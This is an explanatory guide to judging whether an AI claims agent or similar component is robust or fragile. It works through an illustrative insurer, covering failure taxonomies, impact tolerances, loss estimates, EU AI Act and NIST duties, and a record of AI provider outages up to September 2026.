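# Assessing whether an AI component added to an organisation's systems is robust or fragile

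## What makes an added AI component robust or fragile

An AI component is an AI model together with the prompts, data, tools and software through which an organisation uses it. Organisations add these components to existing systems, such as those for answering customers, settling claims, writing software or keeping accounts. Some components only draft text for a person to check. Others are agents, which carry out a task in several steps and can act on other systems, for instance by sending a payment. The model often comes from an outside company, the provider, which runs it on its own servers or supplies it for the organisation to run.

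A trial before purchase mostly shows how a component performs under ordinary conditions. Whether it is robust or fragile becomes clear when the provider's servers stop, a customer writes something nobody foresaw, or a wrong answer goes out unnoticed. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and telephone networks have dealt with such problems for decades, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI. Some of it needs adjusting, because a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) fails in ways that a telephone exchange does not.

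### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer has a claims agent that handles 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's email, finds the policy, checks whether it covers the loss, pays or refuses, and replies. It may pay up to £500 without a person's approval. All figures for this insurer, here and later, are illustrative.

Some of the agent's mistakes matter little, such as a clumsy sentence in a reply. A harmful error is one that costs money, breaks a rule or hurts someone if nobody stops it. For this agent, the harmful errors are wrong payments and wrong refusals.

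To the customer the agent looks like one thing. An assessor has to take it apart, starting from the model and working outwards.

| Part | In the claims agent | One way it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads, decides and writes | It misreads a sentence in an email |
| Provider's servers | The machines on which the model runs | They stop or slow down |
| Prompts | The insurer's written instructions on cover, limits and tone | An instruction is missing or ambiguous |
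| Retrieved data | The policy record and the terms of cover | The record is out of date |
| Tools | Functions that search policies, send payments and send emails | A payment request times out and the agent pays twice |
| Connecting software | The program that passes emails to the model and results to the next step | It cuts off the end of long emails |
| People | Claims handlers, supervisors and the staff who edit the prompts | A handler approves a payment without reading the claim |

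A dependency is something outside the component that must work, or stay available, for the component to work. The provider's servers, the people, the database that stores the policies and the bank that executes the payments are all dependencies. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, and argues that nobody can judge technical reliability apart from human reliability.

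Governments have begun to recommend inventories of this kind. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a structured record of a system's components and their supply chain. The group treats AI systems as software systems, so it adds the AI entries to the ordinary parts list. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI*, a machine-readable version, has seven headings: metadata, system-level properties, models, dataset properties, infrastructure, security properties and key performance indicators. None of these headings is for people, so an insurer that relied on the G7 list alone could leave out the claims handlers who would have to do the work in an outage.

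The model is the part the insurer knows least about. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues warned in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that off-the-shelf components can bring known and unknown faults into a system, and that their specifications may be incomplete or even incorrect. A bought-in language model is an extreme case, because no specification could list the emails it will misread.

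### Robustness, resilience and fragility

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change. The claims agent is robust to the extent that it still decides correctly when an email is misspelt, rambling or written in Polish. Resilience is the whole service's ability to keep going or recover after something has failed. It usually depends on a fallback, which is another model, a simple program or a manual process that takes over when the component fails.

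An insurer can have a robust AI component in a service with no resilience, or a resilient service around a component that isn't robust. Suppose one insurer buys an excellent model, which gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong even when the emails are odd, and then lays off the staff who used to do the work. When the provider's servers go down for a day, 1,000 customers wait. A second insurer buys a weak model, which gets 100 claims in 1,000 wrong, but a simple program checks each decision against the policy record before the insurer pays, and claims handlers redo whatever the program rejects. As long as the check catches every error, customers get correct decisions despite the poor model, and when the model stops, the handlers can at least deal with the urgent claims.

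The second insurer's results depend heavily on its check catching every error. If the check misses two errors in a hundred, two wrong decisions a day reach customers, twice as many as the good model produces with no check. The weak model is a workable choice only for an insurer that has measured its check as carefully as its model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between a system's own capability and its reliability, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits.

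Researchers and lawmakers use these words in several ways, which matters when a contract promises "robustness" or "resilience". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising, defines robustness much as above, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, achieved chiefly through redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms. On that reading, a supplier might call a component robust because it has a backup server, even if the model misreads one email in ten.

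The meaning of "resilience" is no more settled. The researcher Woods, whose scheme *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adopts in part, distinguishes four meanings: recovery after a disturbance, robustness itself, the ability to stretch when demands exceed the design, and the ability to keep adapting over the long run. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise includes learning from one disruption to prepare for the next. A buyer does better to ask each supplier which event it has in mind and what performance it promises during and after that event.

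Fragility is the tendency for a small disturbance to cause a large or lasting loss. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, explain the idea with a coffee cup. A cup survives countless small knocks and breaks in one fall, so the harm must grow faster than the shock. If H(z) is the harm from a shock of size z, then for a fragile object, up to the point at which it breaks,

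H(n × z) > n × H(z), for any n greater than 1.

One large shock does more harm than the same total shock spread across several small ones. In the claims service, for example, suppose the insurer's remaining handlers can process 100 claims a day by hand. A half-hour outage strands about 62 claims, which the handlers clear before the evening. Sixteen such outages on separate days leave no customer waiting overnight. A single eight-hour outage, which has the same total length, strands 1,000 claims and leaves 900 customers waiting overnight. Availability (the share of time in which a service can be used) is the same in both cases, so a buyer who compares only availability figures cannot tell them apart.

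Taleb and Douady add that structures built to withstand a set level of stress, and liable to collapse beyond it, are especially vulnerable to mistakes about how large the stress can get. A team of handlers just big enough for last year's outages is one example. The insurer can use their detection method without estimating how probable a long outage is, by doubling the length of an imagined outage and checking whether the loss more than doubles. Going from one hour to two raises the number of customers left waiting from 25 to 150.

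### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures as steps in a sequence. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

Suppose the insurer's prompt contains no rule for reading dates. This fault stays dormant while every customer writes dates with the day first. Then an American customer reports a burst pipe on 03/04, meaning 4 March, and the agent records 3 April. The fault is now active, and the wrong date in the agent's notes is an error. The policy ended on 31 March, so the agent refuses a valid claim. The service has now failed, because the error has reached the customer. The refusal also enters the ledger that the finance department uses to estimate what the insurer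 owes, where it becomes a new fault in a different system. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls these steps activation (from fault to error), propagation (from error to failure) and causation (from failure to the next fault).

Many errors never cause a failure. If the policy had run to December, the wrong date would not have changed the outcome. Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons. The system may contain redundancy, deliberate or accidental, that stops the error, or it may never need the faulty information or may overwrite it before use. The insurer can interrupt the chain from fault to failure at any stage, by adding a date rule to the prompt, by having the agent query ambiguous dates, or by having a person review refusals. But a month's trial without failures is weak evidence that the component has no faults, because the trial customers may all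 have written British dates.

The wrong refusal is also a silent failure: the component keeps running, but its output is wrong or degraded and nothing signals the problem. Older engineering texts can mislead here because they may use the term differently. Avižienis and colleagues apply "silent failure" to a system that delivers nothing at all, and would class the insurer's problem as an unsignalled content failure.

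"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unthinking or unwilling. One system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures, so an insurer with no fallback trusts its AI provider completely, whatever its managers think of the provider. Adding a fallback reduces the dependence only if the fallback can survive whatever made the component fail. When several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, if the component refuses a valid claim because its prompt lacks a date rule, a backup model using the same prompt would refuse the claim too.

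### How an AI component differs from ordinary software

A language model may give different outputs for the same input, whereas an ordinary program in the same state usually gives the same one. The claims agent might pay a claim at ten o'clock and refuse an identical one at eleven. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents they tested were weak on consistency, which means giving the same result each time a task is repeated. One correct decision in a trial is therefore weak evidence that the agent will decide the same claim correctly again. The difference from older software is partly one of degree, since Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large programs are "elusive" and appear only under rare combinations of conditions. But a programmer who can reproduce such a fault can usually find the lines of code to correct, whereas a model's decision can't be traced to lines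 of code in this way.

The organisation also has less control over changes to the component. A provider can replace a model on its own servers unless the contract allows version pinning, which keeps the same model version in use until the organisation chooses to change it. A change to a model can affect any answer it gives, whereas an update to ordinary online software, such as an invoicing program, typically affects particular functions. NIST's list of AI risks includes changes during training that may fundamentally alter performance.

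The agent's wrong answers are also hard to spot. Ordinary software can produce wrong figures without warning, but it often fails visibly, with an error message or a blank screen. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, its reply is as courteous and well argued as a correct refusal. A supervisor can't tell from the reply alone whether the decision is correct. Someone has to check it against the email and the policy, which can take as long as deciding the claim.

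For a tester, the hardest difference is in the inputs. If customers filled in a web form with a date, an amount and a cause of loss from a fixed list, the insurer could write down the kinds of entry and test each one, but it cannot write down every email that customers might send. Some will describe two losses at once, some will quote an earlier refusal, and a few may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST's list of ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software includes the difficulty of determining what to test and of predicting how large models will fail.

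Mishra and colleagues attribute the problem to a model's environment. Traditional software runs in a fairly stable environment, whereas a model's performance depends heavily on conditions that change, and some of its errors are irreducible. If they are right, no amount of testing will give an insurer a component that never fails. The insurer needs evidence from before deployment of how often the agent goes wrong, and a service that can keep working despite the remaining errors.

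### How many organisations assess AI tools before deployment

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% said their organisation reviews its tools periodically and 24% said it does so once, while 29% reported no process and 7% did not know.

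The rise is believable, but its size is less certain. The World Economic Forum reports that its 2026 figures come from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, who answered between 25 August and 1 October 2025. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321, who answered in September and October 2024. Part of the 27-point rise may reflect this change in who took part. The 2026 sample also included 316 chief information security officers, and an organisation that employs one is probably more likely than most to check its tools.

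The larger limitation is that the survey question covered only security. The insurer could truthfully answer yes after checking its claims agent for data leaks, even if it never checked what happens when the provider's servers stop or how many valid claims the agent refuses. At most 64% of the organisations surveyed had a process for checking those things as well as security, and the true share is presumably a good deal lower.

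## Setting the limits of acceptable failure

If an organisation tests an AI component before deciding how much failure it can accept, it can call almost any result good enough. Suppose the claims agent makes 5 harmful errors in a trial of 1,000 claims. The manager who proposed the agent can say that it decided 99.5% of claims correctly, while a sceptical colleague can say that it would make five wrong payments or refusals every working day. Both are right, and the trial results don't show whether that error rate is acceptable. The agent would have failed if the insurer had agreed beforehand to accept it only if it made fewer than 1 harmful error in 1,000 claims.

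### From the service to the person harmed

An assessor should start with the service that customers receive, because the importance of a model's work depends on the service it supports. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* obliges financial firms to identify their important business services and advises them to treat each distinct service separately. The factors to consider include how many clients use the service, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere. All three make settling claims an important service. A customer with a burst pipe, for example, can't take the claim to another insurer. In *Operational resilience*, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' financial soundness, says it expects only a short list of external-facing services, which would exclude a tool that summarises the insurer's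 internal meetings.

The next question is whether the component advises or acts. This agent pays and refuses claims by itself. If it only drafted decisions for a claims handler, an error would harm someone only when the handler let it through. But a handler who approves 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, so a component that advises that handler is close to acting alone.

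Some actions are easier to undo than others. The insurer can ask for £400 back if it paid by mistake, though some customers will have spent it. It can reverse a wrong refusal by paying the claim, but only after somebody finds the mistake. A customer who believes the refusal letter won't complain, and may live under a wet ceiling for a month. For each action the component can take, the assessor should record who can reverse it, how soon, and what the customer will have lost by then.

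The assessor also needs to know how many cases will pass before anyone notices a problem. If deciding a claim takes a handler 12 minutes, a handler who misunderstands a new policy term can get at most 40 claims a day wrong. The agent could apply the same misunderstanding to all 1,000 of the day's claims. If the insurer reviews decisions once a month (every 20 working days), 20,000 claims go through between reviews.

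Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the organisation that chose the component. An insurer that counted only its own losses would record a wrong payment as a loss but a wrong refusal as a gain, even though the refusal harms the customer. Harm can also fall unevenly among customers. If a component makes one harmful error a day in 1,000 claims, and that error is always among the 20 claims in Polish, the error rate is 1 in 1,000 overall but 1 in 20 for Polish-speaking customers. The FCA tells firms to consider clients' vulnerabilities and possible financial losses, as well as how many clients a disruption would affect.

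### Three methods to borrow

The idea of an impact tolerance comes from UK financial regulation. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* describes it as the first point at which a disruption to an important service would cause intolerable harm to consumers or a risk to market integrity. Firms must be able to stay within the tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption. ICSR's *Operational Resilience Briefing 1* (2020), which summarises the proposals behind the rules, explains that boards and senior managers set the tolerance on the assumption that disruption will occur. They express it as a length of time and can add a maximum number of customers or transactions.

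Assuming that disruption will occur suits AI well, because a supplier can't then answer every question about failure by promising that failure is unlikely. The weakness is the emphasis on time. People can see when a disruption measured in hours begins, but an agent that wrongly refuses valid claims counts as working perfectly by that measure. The regulators' lists of factors offer a partial remedy. The FCA's list includes loss of data integrity, and a tolerance that counts customers could count those who received a wrong decision. But ICSR notes that firms set a tolerance for a single disruption, and a few wrong refusals a day for a year don't look like a single disruption.

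In continuity planning, which prepares organisations for fires, floods and computer breakdowns, the recovery time objective is the target time for getting a system running again after it stops. It needs to be shorter than the service's impact tolerance, to leave room for delays. For AI, it is difficult to decide what counts as recovery. If the provider brings its servers back with a different version of the model, the agent is running again but may decide claims differently. Restarting the agent also doesn't correct the wrong decisions it made before it stopped, or process the claims that arrived in the meantime.

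Engineers in manufacturing and aviation use a third method, failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a system can fail and score each one, commonly from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They then rank the failures by the product of the three scores. The scores below are illustrative.

| Failure of the claims agent | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
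|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wrongly refuses valid claims | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| It pays a claim twice | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| The provider's servers stop for four hours | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| A bad change to the prompt makes it pay £500 on every claim | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Unlike the other two methods, this one puts silent failures at the top of the list. Its arithmetic is rough, though, because the scores are only ranks, and a severity of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a 5. The last two rows have the same product, yet a four-hour outage is a nuisance and the bad prompt could cost the insurer half a million pounds in a day. The method also depends on somebody thinking of each failure in advance, which is hard when customers can write anything, and on frequencies that can change overnight if the provider changes the model.

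### The cost of undetected errors

Money gives an insurer a way to compare a wrong refusal with an outage. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance along these lines, intended to help organisations describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other business risks. For errors that go unnoticed, a simple estimate is

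loss = cases per day × harmful error rate × cost per error × days until detection.

Suppose the claims agent makes harmful errors in 0.5% of claims, each costs £300 on average (counting customers' losses as well as the insurer's), and nobody notices for 20 working days. The loss is

1,000 × 0.5% × £300 × 20 = £30,000.

A four-hour outage leaves 500 claims to be processed by hand. At 12 minutes each, they take 100 staff hours, which at an illustrative £30 an hour comes to £3,000, a tenth of the loss from the silent errors. Managers are still likely to worry more about the outage, because customers phone about outages but not about errors they haven't found.

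The staff hours understate the impact of the outage because they leave out the effect of delays on customers. At 100 claims a day, the remaining handlers would need five days to clear the queue if the agent could not take any of it back.

The insurer can reduce the loss by improving any of the four factors. Finding the errors after two days instead of 20 reduces the loss to £3,000, as a tenfold improvement in the model would, and is probably easier to arrange. However, the factors are not fully independent, because rarer errors take longer to find. Suppose a handler checks 50 randomly chosen claims a day. At an error rate of 0.5%, the handler finds a harmful error about once every four days, by which time the agent has made 20 of them, costing £6,000. At 0.1%, finding one takes about 20 days, by which time the agent has also made 20 errors, costing £6,000. To reduce the loss before the first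 discovery, the insurer would have to check more claims or get better at choosing which ones to check.

### Rare, very large losses

The £300 in the formula is an average, and very different sets of errors can produce it. The agent makes 100 harmful errors in 20 days. Each might cost £300, or 99 might cost £100 each and one, a wrongly refused claim for a flooded house, might cost £20,100. The total is £30,000 either way. But suppose the second case is true and the insurer finds 25 errors in a five-day trial. There is a three-in-four chance that the flooded house isn't among them. The insurer would then estimate the average cost at £100 and the 20-day loss at £10,000, a third of the true figure.

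The £500 payment limit gives no protection here because it does not apply to the agent's refusals. An insurer worried about such losses could require a person to approve large refusals as well as large payments.

The formula spreads errors evenly, at five a day, but they can also happen all at once. A bad change to the prompt might make the agent pay £500 on every claim it receives. That would cost up to £500,000 in a single day, more than sixteen times the loss in the example, without exceeding the limit on individual payments.

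The formula can't reveal fragility, because doubling any one factor only doubles the loss. An organisation should therefore estimate the worst day separately, by asking what the component could do if every decision it made were wrong until somebody stopped it.

### The insurer's two limits

The insurer sets two limits, both illustrative. The claims service may be unavailable for no more than four hours in any one disruption, and harmful errors must stay below 1 in 1,000 claims.

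A four-hour outage delays 500 claims. The handlers clear 100 that day, so 400 customers wait overnight. The insurer accepts this because the handlers can deal first with urgent cases, such as a home without heating. The FCA also expects a tolerance to suit peak demand. If a storm brings 2,000 claims in a day, a four-hour outage delays 1,000, and the urgent ones alone may exceed the 100 that the handlers can clear. The insurer should check its records of past storms before it commits to four hours. The limit applies to the service, so the agent can be out of action for longer if a fallback takes over in time.

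The limit is fewer than 20 errors in 20 working days, which keeps the loss below £6,000 at £300 per error. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% exceeds this limit five times over. The insurer should measure its handlers in the same way. If they make harmful errors in 4 claims out of 1,000, the insurer is asking the agent to do better than its own staff. The reason for the stricter limit is that one handler's misunderstanding affects at most 40 claims a day, far fewer than the agent's could.

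The limits can conflict. Three hours into an outage, the insurer might be tempted to switch to a poor backup model, which would meet the time limit but break the limit on errors. The FCA advises that a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. It says that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of staying closed until everything works. The insurer can decide beforehand which claims a backup may handle and which must wait.

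### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III lists, and others because they are products covered by Annex I or safety components of such products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I group. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An organisation relying on this exemption would need legal advice on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

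The claims agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the insurance use in Annex III as risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, and settling a claim for a burst pipe is a different activity. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines, published in May 2026, also discuss motor and home insurance, according to *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* (Lehtmets, 2026), but they aren't binding. The Act can apply to a British insurer because it extends to organisations outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026).

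The Act is a useful guide to what lawmakers consider reasonable, even for an insurer outside its scope. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and how the supplier measured it.

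The Act gives no figure for "appropriate". The European Commission's *Recital 74* page makes this depend on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is acceptable in 2027 may not be in 2030. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but only one of the official standards for the Act had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and it covers suppliers' quality management. For now, a buyer will get a declared accuracy figure and have to work out what it means. A model that is 99% accurate on the supplier's test questions might make harmful errors in far more or far less than 1% of real claims.

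The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The duty to suspend matters for the limit on outages, because an insurer could have to stop using its AI agent even when every server is working.

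An organisation may also have a provider's duties under the Act without expecting them. The term "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. An insurer that built a high-risk agent around a bought-in model could therefore owe the provider's duties on accuracy and robustness as well as a deployer's duties.

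### What the NIST framework adds

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and is useful here mainly for organising the work. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), an outside summary, explains the framework's four functions. "Govern" means building a culture of managing risk, "map" means establishing the context and describing the risks, "measure" means analysing them, and "manage" means deciding which to act on and acting. For the insurer, mapping would cover the questions about the service and the people harmed, and measuring would cover the trial. The framework doesn't set a limit on wrong refusals, so the insurer still has to choose its own.

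A companion document from July 2024 covers generative AI, which produces text or images. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact), problems in how people and AI work together, and the integration of components from outside suppliers. All three apply to the claims agent, and an insurer could check the list for failures missing from its own table.

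NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework in the coming revision. Those deletions would not affect limits on outages or mistaken payments, but they might weaken the guidance on errors that fall mainly on one group of customers. The insurer would therefore do well to write its own requirement to measure error rates for each group.

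## Outages and infrastructure shared between providers

The insurer depends largely on other companies' machines to keep any one disruption within its four-hour limit. An assessor needs to find out which machines the claims agent relies on, how often they stop, and whether the fallback relies on the same ones.

### Tracing dependencies downwards

The simplest method is to follow one customer's email through the system. The insurer's application puts the email into a request for the model. A gateway, software that sends requests to models and counts them, passes the request across a network, and a login system checks that the insurer is a customer. The provider's model service then sends the request to a cloud region, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs in one area. Chips in one of those data centres do the calculation. At each step the assessor writes down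 which company is responsible, then asks which other companies it relies on.

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting website Downdetector, divides AI services in a similar way. Its scheme, summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, separates the product that users see, the provider's own routing and login, the cloud, and the access layer, which includes web addresses and protection against bots. A failure in any of these can look the same to a claims handler, who sees only that the agent has stopped.

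Several of these layers have failed since October 2025. On 20 October, a fault in the address system of an Amazon database service led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States, by Ookla's count. On 18 November, an outage at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up web traffic, stopped people from getting past the security check in front of ChatGPT, according to Windows Report's *Global Cloudflare Outage Fixed*. ChatGPT's model may have been running normally. In July 2026, Microsoft's West US region lost services for five hours after routes were accidentally removed from networking equipment, according to *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026).

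Some dependencies are easy to miss because they have nothing to do with AI. In November 2026, a problem during a network upgrade disrupted Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services for about 24 hours, according to *Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (Gupta, 2026). If the insurer receives its customers' emails through Outlook, the claims agent could have been working normally that day but received no claims to read.

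An organisation can also depend on a model provider indirectly, through another company's software. Cursor, a coding tool that relies on outside models, reported an outage on 3 September 2026 because Claude and Grok were both down, as 9to5Google noted. Like Cursor's customers, an insurer that buys a finished claims agent from a software company loses service when a model provider it has never dealt with has an outage.

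### Availability in a chain

A request succeeds only if every part of the chain works. If the parts fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of their availabilities. Suppose the model service is available 99.5% of the time, the gateway and the login system 99.9% each, and the network connection 99.95% (all illustrative). Then

99.5% × 99.9% × 99.9% × 99.95% = 99.25%.

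The chain is down 0.75% of the time, or about 16 hours in 90 days. The model service alone would account for about 11 of those hours, and the other three parts, which look nearly perfect, add about five more.

The calculation leaves out the cloud region and the data centre because the provider's figure should already include any outage they cause. Multiplying them in would count the same hours twice. If the parts tend to fail together, the result is slightly pessimistic, because their outages overlap and the total downtime is smaller. With a fallback, failing together makes the result too optimistic instead, because the fallback can't help while it is down too.

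The insurer works about 64 days in that period, or 512 hours. It would lose just under four of those hours and about 480 claims if outages fell evenly around the clock. But *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) found that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. That is 4 p.m. to midnight in Britain, so an insurer in London that closes at five would be closed for most of the peak, while one in California would be open for nearly all of it.

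The insurer's limit applies to each disruption rather than to the 90-day total, so the assessor also needs to know how long outages last.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 2024, covering eight services. The median time to resolve an incident ranged from 0.77 hours for Anthropic's API to 1.32 hours for ChatGPT. An API is the connection through which another company's software uses a model, and the claims agent would use one. But about 26% of OpenAI's incidents lasted more than three hours, and 6% lasted more than a day. For Anthropic, the figures were about 17% and 8%. An insurer with no fallback could expect some of these incidents to exceed its limit.

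These durations probably overstate the time without service. Many incidents were minor, and the durations include the time the company spent checking that its repair was holding, which averaged 1.6 hours in the incidents whose reports gave the times. Diagnosis can also take up much of an incident. In a three-hour ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, OpenAI spent 2.7 hours finding the cause and ten minutes putting in a fix.

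Two products from the same company can fail together, which limits their use as backups for each other. In the study, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services studied. OpenAI kept its services better separated, and only 8% of its incidents affected all four.

More recent events suggest that this separation has limits. OpenAI logged three incidents on 25 July 2026. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Outage Puts Codex Reliability on Trial*, two of them raised error rates across the APIs, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and the affected components included 12 in the API. OpenAI was still monitoring the last incident, a problem with ChatGPT conversations, on Sunday morning in Europe. When error rates are elevated, some requests fail and others succeed, so the claims agent might have kept working through the day with some failures. But a second OpenAI model behind the same API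 would have been a poor fallback.

Ookla's figures suggest that disruption has become much more common. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla studied user reports from the United States from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, it counted six days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day on which two services had trouble counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

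Much of this rise could come from the way Ookla counts disruptions. It counts a day as a disruption if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period. Claude received almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025, which pulls its median down almost to the level of its quietest days after that. If a service gains 20 times as many users and stays as reliable, it will get about 20 times as many reports, so ordinary days can count as disruptions. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, so if its median was below 283, an average day that month counted as a disruption.

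The rule has the opposite effect on ChatGPT, which had only two such days in early 2026, even though it had four of the five largest daily totals in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. A service that always attracts many complaints reaches ten times its median only during a very large failure. Without Claude, the first-quarter total rose from at most six to 12, a much smaller increase than the headline figure.

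However, Claude's reliability seems to have fallen. In *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), the Uptime Institute put the availability of Claude's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, which means roughly 20 hours of downtime. Chu and colleagues had calculated 99.92% for the period to August 2024, equivalent to less than two hours of downtime in 90 days. Both figures come from Anthropic's reports of its outages and don't depend on how many people complained.

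### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning in the United States. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but all three services going down at once is unusual. The times below are Pacific time, eight hours behind Britain.

| Service | Start of trouble | End of trouble | Company's explanation |
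|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | About 6:30 | About 10:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 or 9:55 | A "routing error" |

OpenAI's incident has two end times because it came in two parts. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix for the routing error at about 8:17 and later recorded another period of raised error rates. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of the company's log, lists the incident as closed at 9:55.

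Google's Gemini also drew some complaints, but Google announced no outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that Google's published service history lists no Gemini incident for that day.

None of the companies explained much. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the outage to the routing error, but the company's incident notice gave no cause. SpaceXAI was the most specific. It apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), but did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. A day later, Landymore (2026) published an article titled *Nobody Will Say Why Every Major AI Chatbot Suddenly Went Down Yesterday*.

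Later evidence is against an early theory that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, caused the outages. 9to5Google had pointed out that all three companies used Azure and that user reports about it had risen that morning. But Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for that day in Microsoft's published history of Azure incidents for the East US region, where the fault was supposed to lie. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. The rise in complaints about Azure may have come from problems with Microsoft's email services, which The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026) reported that day.

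For Claude and Grok, the Memphis data centre is a more plausible link. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity there from SpaceX. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The two services also failed within minutes of each other. However, Anthropic has not confirmed the connection, and it also uses capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A week earlier it had blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different incident, but made no such statement about this one.

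ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to Memphis, because it began more than an hour after the others and OpenAI has not linked the two. ITPro reports that users of X suggested people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would explain the delay, but OpenAI has said nothing to support it. The possibility matters to anyone planning a fallback, because two providers that share no equipment can still fail together if one provider's customers all switch to the other at once.

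Nobody has established a common cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that without knowing it, organisations can't assess how likely such a failure is to happen again.

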